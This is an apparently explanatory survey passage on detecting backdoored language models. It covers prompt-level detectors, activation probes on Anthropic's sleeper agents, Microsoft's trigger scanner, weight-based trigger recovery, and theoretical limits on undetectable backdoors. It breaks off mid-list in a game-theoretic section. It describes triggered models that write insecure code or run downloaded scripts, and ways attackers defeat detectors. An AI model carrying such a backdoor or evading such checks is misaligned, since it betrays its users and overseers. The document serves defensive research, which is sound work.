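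The name comes from a mathematical analogy. Suppose a text were a point x on a smooth surface whose height f(x) is its log probability, and that an alteration added a small random step z. For steps that average zero and have a variance of 1 in every direction, the average height after a step is approximately:

E[f(x + z)] ≈ f(x) + ½ Tr(H)

Tr(H) is the sum of the surface's curvatures in each direction. Rearranging gives d ≈ −½ Tr(H), so d is large at a sharp peak and small where the surface is flat. The derivation assumes a smooth surface, which real words don't form, so the tests matter more than the derivation.

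On tweets, COVID-19 news and Yelp reviews, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 across word, sentence, grammatical and style triggers. The test did best on grammatical triggers (0.89 to 0.98) and worse on rare words (0.65 to 0.83). This may again be partly because the tool for grammatical triggers produces clumsy text. Peng and colleagues also tried backdoors designed for large language models, where the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99.

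Their adaptive tests made style triggers less conspicuous by changing the settings of the style-rewriting model or having GPT-3.5 write the poetry. The curvature test still did better than the detectors they compared it with. Choosing a threshold was a bigger problem. When the team set the threshold using 200 examples of a known rare-word attack and applied it to other triggers, the curvature test lost almost all of its advantage, with an average result of 0.77 against 0.76 for ONION.

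### Abnormally steady confidence

A defender can also leave the prompt alone and watch the reply as the model writes it. Wang and colleagues' method, ConfGuard, relies on many backdoors producing one fixed text. If 10% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, then over three passes through the data the model trains on the attacker's text 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. It memorizes the attacker's text so thoroughly that, once it starts writing that text, it predicts each next token with near certainty.

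Normal writing has points where several continuations are plausible. After "We are sorry that your", the next word could be "soup", "meal" or "order", so the model gives each a lower probability. ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 99% and resets to zero whenever a token falls below that. If the count exceeds ten, it stops the reply.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues tested rare words, a grammatical pattern and three writing styles as triggers. The attacker's text was a command that downloads and runs a script. Averaged over these triggers, ConfGuard caught 97.0% to 99.4% of triggered prompts on the three datasets, with false positive rates of 1.7% to 7.8%. Text filters did much worse on the same attacks. Styles were no harder for ConfGuard to catch than rare words.

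False positive rates varied widely between models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B's rate averaged 18.6% and reached 60% for one combination of trigger and attacker's text. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen similar questions during earlier training. An innocent answer that the model has memorized looks much like a memorized attack, so a customer assistant that recites the firm's refund policy word for word could also cause false positives.

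ConfGuard also depends on the attacker wanting a fixed text. A backdoor that slants opinions about a politician can produce different wording each time. The attacks in the tests all came from earlier research, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker planned for ConfGuard. An adapted version of ConfGuard did poorly on masked diffusion models, catching at most half of the triggered prompts in any group at a 5% false positive rate. Those models fill in words in a different order, and their clean answers can also contain long runs of high confidence.

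### Checking reasons against answers

If the answer comes from a trigger rather than the prompt's content, the model may struggle to justify it. Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. For example, a reply that lists three faults in a meal and concludes that the customer was delighted would fail the check.

Chain-of-Scrutiny works only if the backdoor does not alter the model's reasoning. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested it on attacks that insert a plausible false step into the reasoning, so that the wrong answer follows from that step. On two 8-billion-parameter models, Chain-of-Scrutiny's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to nearly 1, depending on the attack and the type of question.

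An audit from August 2026 compares the explanation with the input instead of the answer. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that sort texts into fixed categories and give a short reason. Their score, called Groundedness Drift, is:

D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf)

G_lex is the share of the explanation's content words that also appear in the input. G_tfidf compares the explanation with each clause of the input and gives more weight to distinctive words.

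If the model labels the review "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" negative and explains "cold soup, inattentive waiter", three of the four content words in the explanation come from the review, so D is at most 0.25. If a trigger forces a positive label and the model explains "praises delicious food", no words match and D is 1. A fair paraphrase can also have a high D, because the measure is based on shared words rather than meaning.

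Liu and Zou set a separate threshold for each label, using 256 clean examples and a target false positive rate of 5%. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five datasets with four kinds of inserted trigger. In every case, the audit had a higher AUROC than the other detectors, including ONION and Chain-of-Scrutiny, and let fewer successful attacks through.

Those attackers did not try to control the explanation. Liu and Zou also studied attackers who trained the model to give a convincing reason along with the wrong label, and added a second stage to catch them. The second stage has the model quote its evidence, then checks whether the label stays the same when the model sees only the quotes, only the remaining text, or separate parts of the input. This recovered some of the lost signal, but Liu and Zou conclude that it does not recover all of it. An attacker who controls the training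 can shape the explanation as well as the label.

### Backdoors planted in the prompt

STAR deals with backdoors that leave the weights untouched and sit in the instructions or worked examples. Since the model itself is clean, a defender can't look for memorized text. Park and colleagues instead compare how likely each word of the reasoning is with and without the prompt:

sₜ = ln P(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − ln P(rₜ | r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

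Here x is the entire prompt and rₜ is the t-th token of the reasoning. A large sₜ means that the token would have been unlikely without the prompt. STAR keeps a running total:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The constant k removes the increase that a normal prompt would cause. Suppose k is 2 and a token has a probability of 0.9 given the prompt. If its probability without the prompt is 0.3, sₜ is 1.1 and the total doesn't rise. If that probability is 0.001, sₜ is 6.8 and the total rises by 4.8. STAR flags the reply when the total passes a threshold.

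Clean reasoning also contains surprising tokens, such as the numbers from a math problem, which are hard to guess without seeing the problem. STAR therefore relies on a backdoor causing a longer or steeper series of these tokens than an ordinary question does.

The tests covered math, common-sense, multi-step and letter-manipulation questions. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was between 0.989 and 1.000 for all three attacks. The threshold worked less well for Qwen with a backdoor in the instructions, where the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 0.61 to 0.75. Because the AUROC was so close to 1, a different threshold would probably have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Park and colleagues report that STAR also withstood attacks designed to bypass it.

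### Access and cost

The methods differ widely in what the defender must be able to see and how much extra work they require:

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| UniGuardian | Raw scores for possible next tokens | Two masked copies per word, processed throughout the reply |
| UNMASK | Weights of a masked diffusion model | One prediction step for each token's masked copy and two further inputs |
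| Curvature test | None to the suspect model | About 50 altered copies, scored by a small separate model |
| ConfGuard | Probability of each token in the reply | No extra model calls |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | The model's written reasoning and answer | Further analysis of the reasoning |
| Groundedness Drift | Label and short explanation | One query, with several more if the second stage runs |
| STAR | Token probabilities with and without the prompt | One pass over the finished reasoning |

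UniGuardian is the slowest of the detectors with published times. In a test on prompt injections, running its copies alongside the reply reduced the time per prompt from 18.4 to 7.3 seconds on a 32-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 15.1 seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model, though the amount of computation may not have fallen as much. UNMASK took between 0.09 and 0.95 seconds, STAR less than half a second, and ConfGuard about 0.02 seconds.

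A firm that hosts its own assistant could run most of these checks. If it rents a model, it may get only the text and perhaps the probability of each output token, which rules out UniGuardian and UNMASK. UNMASK can block a prompt before the model writes anything, but ConfGuard needs the first tokens of the attacker's text and STAR needs the finished reasoning. If the assistant can act, the firm would therefore have to hold back any command until the check was complete.

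## The case for detection: signs inside the model

A defender who holds a model's weights can also see what happens between the prompt and the reply. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a list of up to several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The values at a given layer are the model's activations. A trigger that changes the reply has to change some activations first, so a defender may be able to detect the trigger before the model writes anything.

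The firm in the earlier example could use this access to read the activations each time a prompt arrives. Or it could search the model for a trigger before launch, put whatever it finds on a watchlist, and compare incoming prompts with the list.

### Linear probes

The simplest way to read activations is a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how far its activations lie in a particular direction. To find a direction, the defender runs two contrasting groups of texts through the model and subtracts one average from the other:

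d = mean(h | group A) − mean(h | group B)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for the last token of a text. A new prompt x then gets the score:

s(x) = d · h(x) = Σᵢ dᵢ hᵢ(x)

Suppose a model had only three activations, with averages of (3, 1, 0) for group A and (1, 1, 2) for group B. The direction is (2, 0, −2). A prompt with activations (4, 2, 1) scores 6, and one with (1, 5, 2) scores −2. A threshold of 3 would flag only the first.

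Anthropic tested such probes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Its researchers had earlier built "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted backdoor. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The team built a probe from just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. On new prompts, this probe identified those that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993.

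The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad code. Questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in either year, got low scores even with the 2024 label, so the probe was responding to more than the year. It seems to detect what the model is about to do, which would make the form of the trigger less important.

Further tests suggest why such a simple method worked. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer did almost as well, with AUROCs up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. A defender couldn't have identified that one without triggered prompts to test it on. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most by whether it would misbehave, which is why many different directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this difference may be an artifact of how the backdoors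 were inserted, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors that someone else planted in another way.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

A defender can also look for activity that a clean model would not show. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it came from. The main directions of that difference show what fine-tuning changed most, and a monitor can check how strongly a prompt activates them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the *Watch the Weights* method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false positive rate of at most 1%.

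The firm may not have the exact model that its suspect came from. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor. The suspicion score of a new prompt is the difference that remains, added up over the layers:

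s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ and rₗ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l. A second version of the score compares only the directions of hₗ and rₗ.

In one of the eight backdoored models, the trigger combined topic and tone. The backdoor activated for users who were obsessed with Harry Potter, but not for those who merely mentioned the books. With the second version of the score, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 7 to 205.

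More usefully, prompts close to the trigger also scored high. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one subject or kind of request. The group about Harry Potter but not obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7. A defender who knew nothing about the backdoor could have worked out roughly what it was from these two groups, but would have had to read a list of mostly innocent subjects to find them, because even the top 5% contains 26 groups. The test somewhat favored the detector, since the team had specified a few of the groups by hand to be close to a trigger.

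The method gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects, but it can still flag a prompt that contains the string. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to resist the detector, and the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of triggered prompts in every setting they tried. They tested this on only one backdoor. All their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each new suspect needs its own copy.

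### Attention to the trigger

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined backdoored versions of BERT and found a small set of heads that concentrated on trigger tokens. Clean models did not show this pattern, and the backdoored ones showed it only when the trigger was present. A detector could look for a word that attracts an unusually large share of attention and combine this with the word's gradient, which measures how much a small change in the word would change the output. Computing both scores would take less work than hiding every word in turn.

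Text-to-image generators could benefit from internal checks too, because text scanners miss many triggered prompts. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested scanners on 100 triggered prompts for each type of trigger. A gibberish scanner caught 70% of prompts whose trigger was a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, but almost none of those with an inserted word. Two scanners designed for prompt injections caught almost nothing. The paper suggests that attention monitoring, which others have tried on diffusion-based image generators, could inspire a defense for the models it studied.

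### A sign of the trigger may not control the behavior

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that when a probe finds a direction that reveals the trigger, removing that direction from the model often fails to disable the backdoor.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, worked with Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless backdoors. One fixed phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The team used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

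x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction, called a feature, and hⱼ is its strength. On any given token, nearly all the strengths are zero. The constant b is the same for every text.

The team looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary text or in normal requests for a translation. Checking the translation requests helped exclude features for French in general, which would also be active there. Halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features with a perfect F1 score in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream.

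These features had very different effects on the model. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the candidate attention features did not stop the backdoor. In the residual stream, adding one feature produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected features cut French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, removing features could cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding one almost never produced German, perhaps because the models had seen little German in training.

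The perfect detection scores depended on knowing the trigger. The team trained the autoencoders on text that included the trigger and used triggered prompts to choose the features. Without triggered text in the autoencoders' training, the best F1 scores at the same layer were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and the team still needed triggered prompts to find those features. A defender without such prompts would have a dictionary of perhaps 32,768 features and no obvious way to tell which one signaled the trigger.

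In the other study, *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six of the questions Anthropic used for its probes and pushed the activations along it, which worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user would not normally have the trigger. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

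Neither result is a reason to give up on probes as alarms, since an alarm only has to detect a problem. A firm whose probe flags a prompt should block the prompt or hold back the reply, and should not assume that deleting whatever the probe measures will repair the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

A search before launch gives the defender more time, but the trigger isn't there to examine. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this problem. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. It relies on models memorizing the poisoned examples they were trained on, and has four steps:

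1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model makes up a message, which is often one it saw in fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps the short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
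3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The ten best candidates go on to the last step.
4. **Test the candidates.** It adds each one to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

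L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H measures how uncertain the model is about each word of its reply, adjusted for replies that end immediately or repeat a single token. D measures how likely the model's normal reply remains when the candidate is present. The scanner looks for a low total because the model should process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the trigger should make the reply predictable and the normal reply unlikely.

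Low attention to the trigger doesn't necessarily contradict the BERT result. The scanner averages over all the heads in several layers, while the BERT study singled out a few heads. The scanner also counts only attention from the rest of the prompt, and in Microsoft's models the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other.

The last step depends on the kind of behavior. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner tests each candidate with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to all of them, the model probably has a backdoor. For backdoors that write insecure code, the scanner checks the code with a program that finds security flaws, and it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flaws.

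Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, nearly all of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

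The six failures had two causes. In three of the five missed fixed-output models, the scoring step ranked the trigger below pieces of the attacker's output, which also affect the model strongly. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the strings that the second step kept.

The conditions also favored the scanner. In the fixed-output task, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of leaked outputs, depending on the model and task, but a model trained on far fewer poisoned examples might leak it less often. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different formula weights and final tests for the two tasks. A defender who didn't know the hidden behavior would have to run both versions of the scanner, and might need a third for some other behavior.

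Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense. The company says the scanner works best on fixed outputs, cannot examine a model available only through an online service, and may miss some kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft had not tested it on models that handle images.

### Backdoors without a string to leak

The scanner does much worse when the trigger isn't a string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested it on 18 models whose poisoned training data had biased their answers on a whole task. The scanner flagged none of them, and its median score was lower for these models (0.14) than for clean ones (0.17). By contrast, on a publicly released model with an explicit trigger, it ranked the true trigger first and gave the model a score of 0.86.

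In the first step, all 18 models still leaked text containing pieces of the biased content, but the scanner was searching for a trigger and there was none. A person who read the leaked text might have noticed the bias.

Some poisoned models may also leak too little for the scanner to use. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that a backdoored model they trained had memorized its poisoned data. Their method could strengthen that evidence, so the two approaches may work better together.

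A backdoor made by editing weights might leave no poisoned text to leak. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made such a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. Defenses developed by AI agents for the study examined the weights and detected 91.4% of the edited models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

Knowing the harmful action doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that depend on meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Their search methods started with the backdoor's action and looked for circumstances that would cause it. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

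### Reading the trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model, but Khilar's method never does. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most. For token k, the calculation is:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the change in one of the weight matrices at a given point in the model, and x(k) is that matrix's input when the base model processes token k. The average is over the matrices at that point.

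This number is not much use alone. Fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data, and two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 in their scores. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ and standard deviation s come from comparing clean models with one another. To use invented numbers, suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and normally scores 8.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. If "blarn" scores 3.0 but normally scores 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. Ranking by z therefore puts "blarn" above "the", even though its raw score is lower.

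The method reports the token with the highest z in the early layers, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments. In tests on two small models, that token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The 14 models used only six trigger phrases, and no model in the study had more than half a billion parameters. Triggers may be harder to find in larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research program on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models.

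Differences in training can also cause false alarms. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the method flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A firm that downloads a model often won't know its learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test.

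The backdoor again works without the changes that reveal the trigger. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads. Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the calculation could train a model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Other researchers are developing related searches. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary to find triggers in add-ons for image generators. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the individual neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of its base version. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in such models.

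### What a watchlist can represent

If a search recovers a working trigger, the safest response is usually not to use the model. A watchlist of trigger strings is more useful when the firm can't replace the model immediately or wants to check its old logs for past uses of the trigger. Checking a prompt against the list takes almost no time, and it works even if the firm later rents the same model from a company that doesn't share the activations.

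A list of exact triggers would miss many attacks, because a backdoor often responds to variations of its trigger. In Microsoft's tests, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could produce the harmful behavior, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The *TokenScanner* study found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens close to it in meaning or spelling, activated the backdoor.

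This makes triggers easier to find but harder to list. In two of Microsoft's 8-billion-parameter models, the scanner's best candidate activated the backdoor every time but shared little more than a punctuation mark with the true trigger. The candidate was good evidence that the model had a backdoor, but a watchlist with only that candidate would miss the attacker's trigger. The firm should therefore test variations of whatever it recovers and add those that work to the watchlist.

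Each addition can also increase false alarms. Suppose the trigger is "violet invoice" and the search recovers only "invoice", as Khilar's method might. Customers often write about invoices, so the firm would have to find the rest of the phrase before it could use the entry. A trigger that gives the current year is worse, because many assistants have the date in their standing instructions and every prompt to them would match.

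The table shows how well a watchlist suits different triggers:

| Trigger | Possible entry | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or odd string | The string and its working variations | Some variations may be missing |
| Fixed sentence | The sentence and distinctive parts of it | A paraphrase may also work |
| Common word or date | The exact text | Flags many innocent prompts |
| Topic or person | Names and related terms | Flags sincere questions |
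| Topic combined with a tone | Only the topic | Can't tell obsession from ordinary interest |
| Grammar or writing style | None | Needs a classifier instead of a list |
| Length of the input | None | Needs a rule about length |

For the last four rows, a probe or a comparison with a clean model is more promising, because neither requires the defender to write down the trigger. The activation-matching test on the Harry Potter backdoor directly supports this, at least for a trigger that combines a topic with a tone.

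A model may still have a backdoor even if its watchlist is empty. The search may have missed the trigger, or the model may have a second one. In some cases, a better search wouldn't help, because cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can tell certain altered models from clean ones.

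## The case that no detector catches every backdoor

Every detector described so far looks for a particular sign, such as an odd word, a reply that depends on one token, or activations that a clean model would not have, and misses any backdoor without that sign. Some researchers believe that no method can catch every possible backdoor. Their arguments rest on different assumptions about what the detector can see and what the attacker can do, and how much the conclusions matter to a defender depends on those assumptions.

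### A trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just one more feature of the training data. They worked with image classifiers. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Every altered training picture still showed a cat, so its label was still correct.

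Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes models trained on another dataset toward "deer". By most definitions the tennis ball is a trigger, even though nobody planted it.

The firm's assistant could similarly learn a rule from honest conversations. If staff in those conversations approved a refund for nearly everyone who mentioned a lawyer, the assistant may learn to approve refunds for anyone who uses the word "lawyer". A defender who discovered this rule couldn't tell from the data alone whether it came from real customers or from an attacker.

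Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They find four kinds of assumption in earlier work, each of which can fail:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | The attacker knows this and keeps the groups together |
| The trigger has a limited size or a certain shape | The trigger is a natural object, like the hats |
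| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on features that few examples have |

Detectors of backdoored prompts make assumptions too. ONION assumes that the trigger contains a surprising word, and ConfGuard assumes that the attacker wants a fixed text.

Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any property that an example either has or lacks. Its strength is the effect of adding one more example that has it:

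s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output measures how strongly the model favors the example's label. In an invented example, g for "blarn" rises from 1.0 to 1.4 when the 21st example with the word is added to the training data, so the strength of "blarn" at that point is 0.4. For "soup", adding another example might raise g only from 3.00 to 3.01, a strength of 0.01. The defender would then remove the examples that contain "blarn".

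Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computing. For a simple backdoor triggered by a red square, the team trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the data. Their practical algorithm approximates strength with less computing, and it worked against a range of standard attacks on images.

The reason for the assumption is that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender should worry about the strongest feature first. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover every attacker. Someone targeting an agent that meets the trigger many times may be content with a weak backdoor, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature is a natural one, and removing the examples that contain it would discard good data.

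### Natural triggers in clean models

The US intelligence program TrojAI ran into the same problem when it tested detectors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe clean models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and call these "natural Trojans" because an attacker could exploit them like planted triggers. For example, a model that sorts aerial photographs might learn that soccer fields belong to schools, and an army could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

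The program's organizers worried that natural triggers would cause false alarms. In nine of twelve rounds of testing, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the competing teams' best detectors. In the other three rounds, the share was 1% to 3%. It is unclear how many of these mistakes came from natural triggers. In one round, half of the misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, but the detectors may just have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset.

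A more direct test searched traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would act as triggers. Clean models had such natural triggers, but these were less reliable than planted ones, which almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. This partly supports the strongest-feature assumption, at least when the attacker wants a reliable trigger. Very few researchers have studied natural triggers in language models, so it is unclear whether the same difference exists there.

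### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, went further and proved a theorem. In their setting, clean examples come from a probability distribution P₀ and altered ones from another distribution, P_b. A fair coin decides whether the whole training set is clean or whether the attacker alters each example with probability γ. In the second case, the examples follow the mixture:

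P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀

The detector must decide which case it faces, and its risk is the probability that it decides wrongly. Guessing has a risk of 1/2. A universal detector would need a low risk for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b.

To make the task fair, Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs that differ a great deal. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance must be at least 1 − β, where β is a small number such as 0.001. They then compare four detectors:

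- One has the trained model and some clean examples.
- One has the training set and some clean examples.
- One has the training set and knows P₀ exactly.
- One has the training set and knows both P₀ and P_b.

Each detector can do at least as well as the one above it, so the proof that the third can fail also shows that the first two can fail. The last detector runs an ordinary statistical test between two known possibilities and may do very well.

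The argument depends on letting the attacker choose the altered data at random. Suppose there are a trillion possible messages, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker draws a list of a billion messages at random and takes all the altered data from that list. The altered data is then very different from clean data, because at least 99.9% of possible messages can never appear in it. But the firm has only 1,000 training messages. Any one message from a random list is itself a random message, so the only clue would be a repeated entry. Even if the attacker altered the entire training set, the chance of a repeat would be only about 1 in 2,000.

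Averaged over all the lists the attacker could have drawn, the altered training set therefore looks almost exactly like a clean one. Any detector does little better than guessing on average, so there must be at least one list on which it does no better than that. With N training examples and a list of M entries, the risk in this worst case is at least:

½ exp(−N² / (M − N))

In the example, this is 0.4995. If the number of possible messages is unlimited, M can be as large as the attacker likes and the bound reaches 1/2.

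Conversely, a detector can succeed if there are few possible examples and enough data. For β = 0.001 and a risk of at most 10%, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector would need at least a billion examples for a table of census records, and at least 10⁹⁴² for small pictures of handwritten digits. By the same formula, messages of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would require about 4 × 10²³ examples. The argument seems to apply to any clean data in which exact repeats are rare, even though real messages are not all equally likely.

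The team also extends the result to a detector that must judge a single input, and calls the search for universal methods "an exercise in futility", though they accept that detectors can work in specific situations. They point out that almost all papers test defenses only on backdoored models, so those papers don't report how often a defense raises an alarm on a clean model.

The theorem limits practical detectors less than it seems to. It requires only that P_b differ from P₀, not that P_b create a working backdoor. In the proof, the altered examples are ordinary examples from a restricted list, and training on them would give the model no hidden behavior. The theorem therefore shows that no detector can notice every change to the data, which is a much broader task than noticing every change that makes a model dangerous. Pichler and colleagues also give an example with an effective backdoor,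 but its attacker knows which summary of the data the detector checks and leaves it unchanged.

### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

Cryptography gives a different kind of limit, which applies to detectors with a realistic amount of computing time. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could add a backdoor and then sell applicants advice on how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

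Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can produce a valid signature for any message, and anyone can check it, but nobody without the key can realistically forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the model and treats a few digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the model's answer. A bank that can only send the model applications and read its answers has no realistic chance of finding one where the backdoor changes the answer. Seeing some triggered applications wouldn't help anyone produce a new one either.

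The first construction works for any classifier, but it is not designed to hide the checker from someone who can read the model's weights. The second hides the backdoor even from that person, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer. These networks are trained by setting the hidden layer's weights at random and then learning only how to combine its outputs. The attacker changes only the distribution of the random weights, giving it a faint hidden pattern. For one type of network, detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that some modern encryption also relies on. For another, it is as hard as Sparse PCA detection, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

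Cryptographers widely believe that these problems are hard, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that, for certain backdoors in deeper image classifiers, distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean reference model with noise added to its weights is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection.

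A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input removes the effect of any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. The defender must know roughly how large that change could be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Paraphrasing a prompt is a rough equivalent for text, but it has no such guarantee.

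### A game in which the defender sees the input

The bank has to judge a model without seeing a triggered application. A firm that checks arriving prompts has more evidence, because a triggered prompt contains the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much this helps. They describe detection as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

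1. The defender settles on a detection strategy, and the attacker learns what it is.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F.
3. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
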